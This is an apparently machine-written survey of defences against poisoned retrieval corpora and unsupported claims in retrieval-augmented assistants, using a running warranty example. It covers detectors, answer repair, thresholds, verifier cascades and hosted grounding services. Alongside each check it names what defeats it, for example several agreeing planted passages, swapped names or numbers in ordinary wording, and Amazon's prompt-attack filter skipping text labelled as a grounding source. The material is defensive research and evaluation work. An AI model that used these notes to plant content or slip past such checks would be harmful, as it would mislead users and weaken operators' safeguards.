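The filter could easily go wrong on the warranty question. Patil's results suggest that "two years" and "five years" will have similar embeddings, although the difference should be larger in a short answer than in a long passage. Suppose the similarity is 0.95. Leaving uncertainty aside, the false post would then score 0.05 in the poisoned case. In the clean case, the official terms page is the only source, so the model declines to answer when the filter removes it. That refusal might have a similarity of 0.40 to the original answer, which would give the genuine page a score of 0.60. A threshold high enough to protect the genuine page would also protect the false post.

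The uncertainty term is supposed to prevent this, but *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that planted passages made a model more confident in its answers. If that is typical, removing a planted passage would often increase uncertainty, and the term would add nothing to the score.

In Kumar and colleagues' main test, with 10% of the documents poisoned, the filter cut attack success from 10.1% to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they ran each condition once, with between 33 and 190 questions open to attack, and at most one of the retrieved passages was planted. They say the method's central weakness is that several planted passages can agree with each other. They propose removing passages one after another to address this, but they haven't yet measured how well it works.

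A removal test is more useful when the source's provenance is also known. It is expected that an answer will depend on a page that the maker signed, but dependence on a forum post is a reason to distrust the answer.

### Tracing influence inside the model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for a phrase that drives the answer from several passages at once. Their system, TRACE, runs before the model writes its answer. It measures how strongly each token x_i in a passage affects the probability of a fixed opening y, "Yes, the answer is:". The influence of a token is the size of the gradient, which shows how much a small change to the token's embedding would change that probability:

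Influence(x_i) = ‖∇_{x_i} log P(y | x)‖

TRACE then works in two phases:

1. It takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough passages.
2. It replaces the fixed opening with each phrase it has kept, and measures which tokens most affect the probability of that phrase. If the same tokens recur across enough passages, it raises an alert.

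If several forum posts claim a five-year warranty, "five" would probably remain after both phases. The alert would then also show the answer the attacker wanted.

TRACE was tested on three question sets, with five passages planted and five retrieved per question. On its most sensitive setting, it detected more than 90% of attacks for almost every combination of model and question set. On a more balanced setting, it detected over 80% and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions.

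Agreement between genuine passages causes many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and tested them with three models. TRACE raised an alert in 39% of these cases. If three official pages gave the warranty as two years, TRACE might flag "two" for the same reason it flags a planted "five". The researchers say it can't determine whether agreement between passages is benign or malicious.

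TRACE and the removal test miss different attacks. TRACE relies on repetition, so it misses a single planted passage, which is the easiest case for the removal test. The removal test can miss several planted passages that agree, but these give TRACE its clearest signal. TRACE also needs gradients, so only operators who have the model's weights can use it.

### Working backwards from a wrong answer

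Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, avoid having to detect harm by starting with an answer that a user has already reported as wrong. Their system, RAGOrigin, looks for the texts responsible. Suppose a customer reports the five-year answer. The system then takes these steps:

1. It ranks the texts in the collection by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups as large as a normal set of retrieved passages.
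2. It has the generator answer from one group at a time, starting with the most similar, and checks whether the reported answer comes back. It stops once enough groups have produced different answers.
3. It gives each text in the groups it has tried a score that combines its similarity to the question in the retriever's embeddings, how closely its content matches the question, and how much it pushes the generator towards the wrong answer.
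4. It sorts the texts into likely culprits and others by grouping similar scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

This method can find several planted passages that support one another, because it tests passages in groups and doesn't rely on removing a single passage to change the answer. It also works with commercial models, since it doesn't need access to their internals. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 15 attacks on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and report that it consistently identified the planted texts with high accuracy.

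The method depends on an accurate complaint. If a customer wrongly complains about the correct two-year answer, the search would probably flag the official terms page, because that page did produce the answer. A false answer can also come from the generator itself, with no planted text to find. The search begins only after a complaint, so it can't protect the first customer who receives the false answer, but it can help the operator remove the source before others receive it.

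### Reading the generator's attention

When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much it draws on that token. Ren and colleagues found that these weights tend to concentrate on planted passages. To measure this, they add up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each passage, divide by the passage's length, and convert the results into shares w_1 to w_K that sum to 1. They then calculate the entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated:

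H = −Σ_k w_k · log w_k

When four passages each get a quarter of the attention, H is 1.39. If one gets 85% and the other three get 5% each, H falls to 0.59.

Their detector, D-SCAN, combines this measure with similar ones for individual tokens in a simple classifier trained on clean and poisoned examples. They tested it on three sets of questions that require evidence from several documents. Each question had five passages, two of which were planted in the poisoned version. With ten runs per question, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 on the three sets. With a single run, it was between 0.80 and 0.88.

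The choice of questions probably helped, because a model that properly uses several documents to answer a question has to spread its attention across them, so concentration on one is unusual. But a question about a warranty's length can be answered from one sentence on one page, and the generator may well concentrate on that page even when nothing is wrong. Ren and colleagues didn't test single-source questions like this one.

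D-SCAN also detected poisoning when the attack hadn't produced the answer the attacker wanted. That helps find planted documents, but it means an alert doesn't establish that the answer is wrong. Concentrated attention is also only indirect evidence of influence, because the detector never tests whether the answer would change without the passage. Operators who use a commercial model through its provider's interface usually can't read its attention weights.

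### Combining the signals in a trust score

*Trustworthy RAG* combines several of these signals into one number, the Trust Index:

T = 0.4 · F + 0.35 · C + 0.25 · (1 − P)

F measures how strongly the retrieved passages entail the answer, and C measures how well the passages agree with one another. P is the estimated probability that the context is poisoned, based on five signals: wording typical of planted instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within a passage, contradictions between passages, and a passage whose embedding is far from those of the other passages. The system flags the context if the index is below 0.5.

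The formula on its own gives poisoning too little weight. Suppose F is 0.8, C is 0.7 and P is 0.9. Then

T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59

and the context passes although the detector is 90% sure that it is poisoned. Even complete certainty can lower the index by only 0.25. When P is above 0.7, the system therefore multiplies T by

d(P) = 1 − 0.4 · (P − 0.7) / 0.3

For P = 0.9 this is 0.733, which lowers the index from 0.59 to 0.43, and the system flags the context.

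The main tests used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator. Each run had 100 samples, only about 15 of them poisoned, so the intervals are wide.

| Type of planted text | Share detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 100% | 80–100% |
| An added contradiction | 53% | 30–75% |
| Subtle changes, such as misleading qualifiers | 20% | 7–45% |
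| Swapped names or numbers | 0% | 0–20% |
| A mixture of all four | 40% | 20–64% |

The system raised no false alarms in the run with the mixture. Its accuracy there was 91%, but a system that labelled everything clean would have scored 85%.

The average poison score was about 0.99 for contexts with planted instructions, which contain telltale wording. It was about 0.32 for contexts with swapped names and numbers, well below the level at which the extra penalty applies. A passage with a swapped name looks like any other, so adjusting the weights or retrieving more passages wouldn't help. Detecting the change requires knowledge from outside the passages.

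The researchers also recalculated the results for the mixed run with parts of the index removed. Entailment alone, which is in effect a grounding check, detected none of the poisoned samples. The poison detector alone found 53%, but one in five of its alerts was false. The full index found 13% without the extra penalty and 40% with it.

The threshold doesn't transfer well between generators. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to hedge its answers, which lowers the entailment score even when the answers are correct. With that model, the system flagged more than 20 of the 85 clean samples, and its accuracy fell to 71%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its accuracy with Llama was 73%. Both figures are below the 85% it would get by calling every sample clean.

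A test on 40 secure-coding rules gave similar results. The system caught every planted instruction but none of the contradictions or subtle changes. It did detect 58% of the swapped names and values, probably because technical rules refer to the same items, so an altered rule conflicts with the others. But about seven in ten of its alerts were false.

These results measure whether the system detected poisoned context, not whether the generator adopted the false claim. An attack may have failed to change the answer whether or not the system detected it. The study also counts a sample as missed if the altered document was never retrieved, so the system may do somewhat better when the document is retrieved.

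### What each check needs and what defeats it

| Check | What it needs | What it can establish | What defeats it in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trusted collection | A second collection that the attacker can't change and that covers the claim | The answer conflicts with a trusted source | Gaps or outdated entries, or an attacker who can write to both collections |
| Provenance | Signatures or a list of approved documents | Who issued a document, and whether it has changed since | An insider, or an honest mistake in an approved document |
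| Comparing passages | Several independent passages on the same point | Passages disagree, or are unusually alike | A planted majority with varied wording, or a false claim that no other passage addresses |
| Comparing with the model's memory | A model that learned the fact in training | A passage conflicts with what the model learned | Private or recent facts, and errors in the training data |
| Removing one passage at a time | The ability to run the generator again without each passage | Which single passage the answer depends on | Two planted passages that agree; a sole correct source gives the same result as a planted one |
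| Token influence (TRACE) | The model's weights | The same phrase in several passages drives the answer | A single planted passage; genuine agreement can trigger the same alert |
| Responsibility attribution (RAGOrigin) | A report of a wrong answer, and access to the whole collection | Which texts probably caused that answer | A false answer that nobody reports, or a mistaken report |
| Attention (D-SCAN) | The model's internals and labelled training examples | The answer drew mainly on a few passages | Planted text that attracts no unusual attention; questions that one passage answers can look poisoned |
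| Trust Index | An entailment model, a poison detector and a threshold set for the generator | The context has visible signs of poisoning | False facts in ordinary wording that conflict with nothing else retrieved |

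## What should happen when an answer fails, and what does checking cost?

A flag protects the customer only if the system acts on it. In the original warranty answer, the verifier passed the claims about the two-year term and the receipt but flagged the one about resale. The operator then has six main options.

| Response | What the customer gets | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | A message that the assistant can't help | One false statement could do serious harm | The two good claims are lost too |
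| Regenerate it | A new answer | The passages contain the answer, but the generator strayed from them | The new answer may contain a new error |
| Delete the claim | The warranty term and the receipt advice | The claim is an extra that the customer didn't ask for | What remains may mislead |
| Rewrite the claim | "I have no information about resale" | Part of the claim is right or useful | The rewriter may invent something |
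| Warn the reader | The full answer, with the resale claim marked as unconfirmed | Readers can check the sources themselves | Readers may ignore the warning |
| Send it to a person | A later answer from staff | The stakes are high and flags are few | Delay and expense |

Blocking a flagged answer is the safest response if the flag is correct, but also the most wasteful if it is false. The system in He's thesis withheld an answer if any sentence was unconfirmed, and it refused about seven in ten poisoned questions.

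Regeneration needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose the passages don't cover resale and the generator invents an answer every time. If the verifier catches 77.2% of unsupported claims, as GauntletScore did on average, and its errors are independent, an invented answer has a 23% chance of passing on the first attempt. The chance that one passes within three attempts is 1 − 0.772³, or 54%. When the passages lack the answer, a new search is better than regenerating. If the system flags a passage as possibly poisoned, it has to remove that passage before trying again, because the generator will probably repeat the planted claim.

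Deletion can also introduce errors. If the verifier wrongly flags the limescale exclusion and the system deletes it, the remaining sentence, "All repairs are free for two years," is false. The edited answer therefore needs its own check.

*RAGScope* (2026) describes two ways to use a risk score in human review: staff review only the high-risk answers, or the system automatically accepts only the low-risk ones. Only the first policy releases medium-risk answers without review, so the second suits a hospital better than a shop.

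### A test of three repairs

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares deletion with two more elaborate repairs. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. Human annotators had marked unsupported text in 740 of the flagged answers and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with unsupported text, so the system never repaired them.

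Rule-based software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a Qwen model scored each claim against the full source. Claims with a score of at least 0.50 stayed as they were. The other 3,014 went to repair, which the researchers ran in three versions:

- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Substitution** replaces it with the piece of source text that overlaps with it most, and deletes it if that text fails the checks below.
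- **Rewriting** has a smaller Qwen model revise the claim. If the revision fails the checks, the system tries substitution and then deletion.

Before accepting new text, the system checks it for names, dates or numbers that are absent from the source, then runs the verifier on it again. Of the 1,686 rewrites the model proposed, 913 passed. The first check can't catch every bad edit. For example, if the source mentions the shop but says the maker handles repairs, changing this to "The shop handles repairs" adds no new name, so the verifier has to catch the error.

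In one example, the claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison." In another case, substitution replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its confusing menu. The source supported the new sentence, but it was unrelated to the original claim.

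Three models from different families then judged every version. The table shows the share of the 916 answers in which each judge found unsupported content. (Some of the percentages follow from the differences that the researchers report.)

| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
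| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Share of text kept | 100% | 64% | 75% | 80% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of how much the repairs helped varied widely. Deletion cut the rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge and by 4 with Gemma, which flagged nearly everything. Qwen was also the verifier that selected which claims to repair, so its larger figure may partly reflect consistency between its own judgments.

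The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. Of the flagged claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped with text marked as unsupported. Some of the other edits may have been right, since RAGTruth's original annotations miss many errors, but the study's results don't show which edits fixed errors and which damaged good answers.

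The researchers didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete, fluent or useful, and no person rated them. This matters because deleting more text almost automatically improves a grounding score, since an empty answer contains no unsupported claims. Deletion seems a sensible default for additions nobody asked for, but the study gives no reason to prefer it when the flagged claim is the answer to the customer's question.

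### Choosing a threshold

The repair system's threshold of 0.50 was a fixed choice, and an operator can do better by working out what each kind of error costs. Let M be the cost of passing an unsupported claim and F the cost of flagging a supported one. If a verifier's score p were a perfectly calibrated probability of support, passing the claim would cost (1 − p)·M on average and flagging it p·F. The system should then pass the claim when

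p > M / (M + F)

If a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Real scores usually aren't calibrated well enough for this. When Jev put the probability of support at about 0.05, Do Rosario and Atef found that 29% of the claims were supported. A safer method is to collect claims from the operator's own assistant, have people label them, run the verifier, and calculate the cost of each candidate threshold t:

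cost(t) = M × (unsupported claims missed) + F × (supported claims flagged)

This worked example uses Mulakkayala and colleagues' validation data, which covers 6,921 claims, 1,206 of them unsupported. The last three columns give the total cost, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Threshold | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost if M = F | Cost if M = 10F | Cost if M = 20F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,206 | 0 | 1,206 | 12,060 | 24,120 |
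| 0.10 | 254 | 1,098 | 1,352 | 3,638 | 6,178 |
| 0.50 | 171 | 1,549 | 1,720 | 3,259 | 4,969 |
| 0.90 | 108 | 2,217 | 2,325 | 3,297 | 4,377 |

If the two errors are equally bad, none of these thresholds is better than having no check. If the errors are weighted ten to one, 0.50 is the best threshold, although 0.90 is almost as good. At twenty to one, 0.90 is clearly the best. The operator's estimate of how bad each error is can therefore matter more than a small improvement in the verifier.

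The claims used to choose a threshold shouldn't also be used to report how well it works. Using 495 claims, do Rosario and Atef measured the bias this causes for a threshold that decided which of a small model's verdicts to accept. Balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose and tested the threshold on the same claims, and 74.1% when they chose it on one part of the data and tested it on another. The chosen threshold also varied across 1,000 repetitions on different parts of the data. The procedure picked 0.80 in 669 of them and the highest available threshold in 253.

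Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, suggest a more cautious rule for a similar system. They choose the threshold using the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy instead of the best estimate. With about 100 labelled examples, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. But a hundred examples may not be enough for a document assistant. If 5% of its claims are unsupported, a random hundred will contain about five of them, too few to measure what share the verifier catches. The operator can label extra unsupported claims, then weight the error rates for supported and unsupported claims by how common each is in practice.

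### Why a threshold may not suit another generator

A better generator makes fewer errors, which changes the balance of costs even if the verifier behaves exactly as before. In the worked example, about 174 claims in 1,000 were unsupported. Suppose the operator has chosen 0.90 because a missed error costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, then switches to a generator with only 20 unsupported claims in 1,000. With the same error rates, the cost per 1,000 claims is:

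- 416 at a threshold of 0.90
- 273 at a threshold of 0.10
- 400 with no check.

The old threshold has become slightly worse than not checking at all, because nearly all the flags are now false.

Support scores can also shift with the generator and the task. Generators that hedge or paraphrase more tend to get lower scores for correct answers, as Qwen did in *Trustworthy RAG*. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' data, the median score was 0.97 for claims in summaries and 0.56 for claims in answers to questions. The same threshold of 0.50 sent 34% of the first group to repair and 50% of the second. An operator should therefore retest the threshold after changing the generator, the verifier or the kind of question the assistant handles.

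### A strong model, a small one, or both

An operator can send every claim to a strong model, send every claim to a small one, or build a cascade, in which the small model settles the claims it is confident about and a strong model judges the rest. If the small model costs a per claim, the strong one costs b, and a share e of claims goes on to the strong model, the average cost per claim is roughly

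a + e·b

Do Rosario and Atef compared all three arrangements, using Jev as the small model and GPT-6 Astra as the strong one. The cascade compared Jev's confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p, with a threshold. As a control, they also escalated claims at random.

| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
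| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, 30% escalated by confidence | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| 31% escalated at random | 73.4% | – | $2.81 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, with no detectable difference in accuracy. But escalating claims at random did about as well for about the same price. The saving came from sending fewer claims to the expensive model, and the confidence signal added little detectable benefit at this sample size.

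The two models' balanced accuracies were nearly equal, so any mixture of them would score about the same, and Jev alone cost only five cents. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev and was 0.8 points more accurate, a gain that could be due to chance. A stronger reason to use the cascade is that it passed fewer unsupported claims than Jev, though it still passed more than Astra.

Jev's confidence was also better at separating supported from unsupported claims (an AUROC of 0.87) than at separating its correct verdicts from its mistakes (0.72), which is what a cascade depends on. If the system had escalated exactly the claims Jev got wrong, balanced accuracy would have reached 82.9% at a cost of $1.60. Even that ideal cascade would have failed on the 66 claims both models got wrong.

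Li, Miao and colleagues found Jev's confidence more useful on different tasks, mostly choosing the better of two responses. On 1,610 pairs, their cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra at 41% of its price. On 570 pairs from two harder sets, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than Astra. The cascade matched Astra's accuracy on those pairs, but it escalated 74% of them and cost only a quarter less. A confidence signal helps more when the strong model is clearly better and the small model is less confident in the cases where the strong model does better. Neither condition is guaranteed in a grounding check, so operators should compare any cascade with random escalation on their own claims.

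Agreement between two small models is another possible signal. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore's two cheaper models settled 20% of the claims by agreeing, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The third, more expensive model still had to check the other 80%. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the third model alone had a balanced accuracy of 79.6%, not measurably different from the full system's 80.0%.

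RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026) that Hobbs and Hinson describe, avoids the expensive model. It combines the verdicts of ten open-weight judges, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using weights learned from data. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below that of a frontier judge, at about 1/64 of the price. Jev's price was 1/187 of GPT-6 Astra's, so ten small judges aren't necessarily cheaper than one decision model. But because the small judges are open-weight, a vendor can't withdraw or change the operator's copies.

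Model fees may also cost less than the staff time spent reviewing flagged claims. Counts reported by Do Rosario and Atef imply that Jev wrongly rejected 18% of supported claims and Astra 27%. If 50 claims in 1,000 are unsupported and a staff member who costs $30 an hour spends a minute on each flag, reviewing the wrongly rejected claims alone would cost about $86 with Jev and $128 with Astra.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims caught | False alarms | Model fee | Staff cost |
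|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 38 | 173 | $0.05 | $106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 253 | $8.93 | $148 |

Astra catches four or five more errors at an extra cost of about $11 each, mostly for staff time. That is worth paying to prevent a dosing error, but probably not a wrong remark about resale. Staff who see four false alarms for every real error may also start to ignore the flags.

Speed limits the choice when a customer is waiting. Li, Miao and colleagues measured a median of 0.15 seconds for Jev and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, though their timings weren't limited to grounding checks. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives about 0.2 seconds for the company's small verifier on a single graphics processor. Separate checks on ten claims can run at the same time, but a second attempt at the answer can't start until the first has failed.

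### What the hosted checks cover

Companies that don't want to run their own verifier can rent one from a cloud provider. The descriptions below come from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* and Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*.

| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Answer, source texts, task type, and the question if the task is question answering | Answer, source text and question | Answer and up to 200 source texts, with optional labels such as author and title |
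| Output | Whether it found unsupported text, what share of the answer that is, and the passages concerned | One score for grounding and one for relevance to the question | A support score for the answer, citations, and optional scores for each claim |
| What the operator sets | Medical or general subject; fast verdicts or explanations | A threshold for each score, and whether to block or only report | How strong the evidence must be for a citation (0.6 by default) |
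| Limits | Optimised for English only | 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer | 10,000 characters per source text and 4,096 words and full stops in the answer |

Google treats each sentence as one claim, and the whole sentence fails if any part is unsupported. In its example, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but then says the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence gets no citation, and the answer's support score is 0.54. That score is roughly the share of claims that are supported, so an operator using the service as a guard should check each claim's score instead. Google also skips sentences that need no evidence, such as "Here is what I found".

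Amazon's check has two versions. Classic, the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. Standard allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. AWS warns that the same answer can get different scores from each, so a threshold chosen for one needs retesting on the other. AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversational uses of Standard. If an operator later updates the settings without naming the version, the check goes back to Classic. When an answer appears on screen as the model writes it, the customer may read an irrelevant response before the check marks it.

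When an operator labels text as the grounding source in Amazon's service, the other filters skip it, including the detector for prompt attacks. A forum post with a planted instruction can therefore reach the grounding check without being scanned for instructions. To run both checks on the post, the operator has to give it a second label.

Microsoft's service can also correct an answer, though this feature is still in preview. In Microsoft's example, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, the source gives 4.5%, and the service changes the answer to 4.5%. The same feature could make a good answer worse if a source is poisoned. For example, the generator might ignore the false forum post and write "two years". If that post were the only source that gave the warranty's length, the service would change the answer to "five years". Microsoft also limits the answer to 7,500 characters, and customers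 who want explanations must supply their own copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an old model.

None of the three descriptions includes a test of whether the source text is genuine. Microsoft advises customers to make sure their sources are accurate and up to date. Google's author label is whatever the customer enters, so it can't prove where the text came from.

### What an evaluation has to report

A single headline number can favour almost any of these systems. Jev beat GPT-6 Astra on raw accuracy, 79.8% to 78.4%, and lost to it on balanced accuracy, on the same 495 claims. Refusing every question brings the attack success rate to zero. An evaluation of a complete system should therefore report these results together, all at the threshold the operator intends to use:

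- **Errors caught:** the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags, and the share of passed claims that really are supported.
- **Sound answers blocked:** the share of fully supported answers that the system withholds or changes, which error rates for single claims understate.
- **Refusals:** the share of questions that get no answer, reported separately for clean and poisoned questions.
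- **Accuracy on clean questions:** the share answered correctly with the check on and with it off, counting refusals as wrong. People or an answer key have to judge this, since a grounding score can't.
- **Results under poisoning:** the attack success rate beside the share of poisoned questions answered correctly, with at least some attacks designed by someone who knows how the defense works.

Evaluating a system that edits answers also requires human ratings of the edited text, and evaluating a cascade requires measuring the share of cases it escalates and comparing its results with random escalation. Each figure should have a confidence interval. Hobbs and Hinson's interval was about two points wide with 29,320 claims, and a company testing a few hundred of its own claims will get a much wider one.
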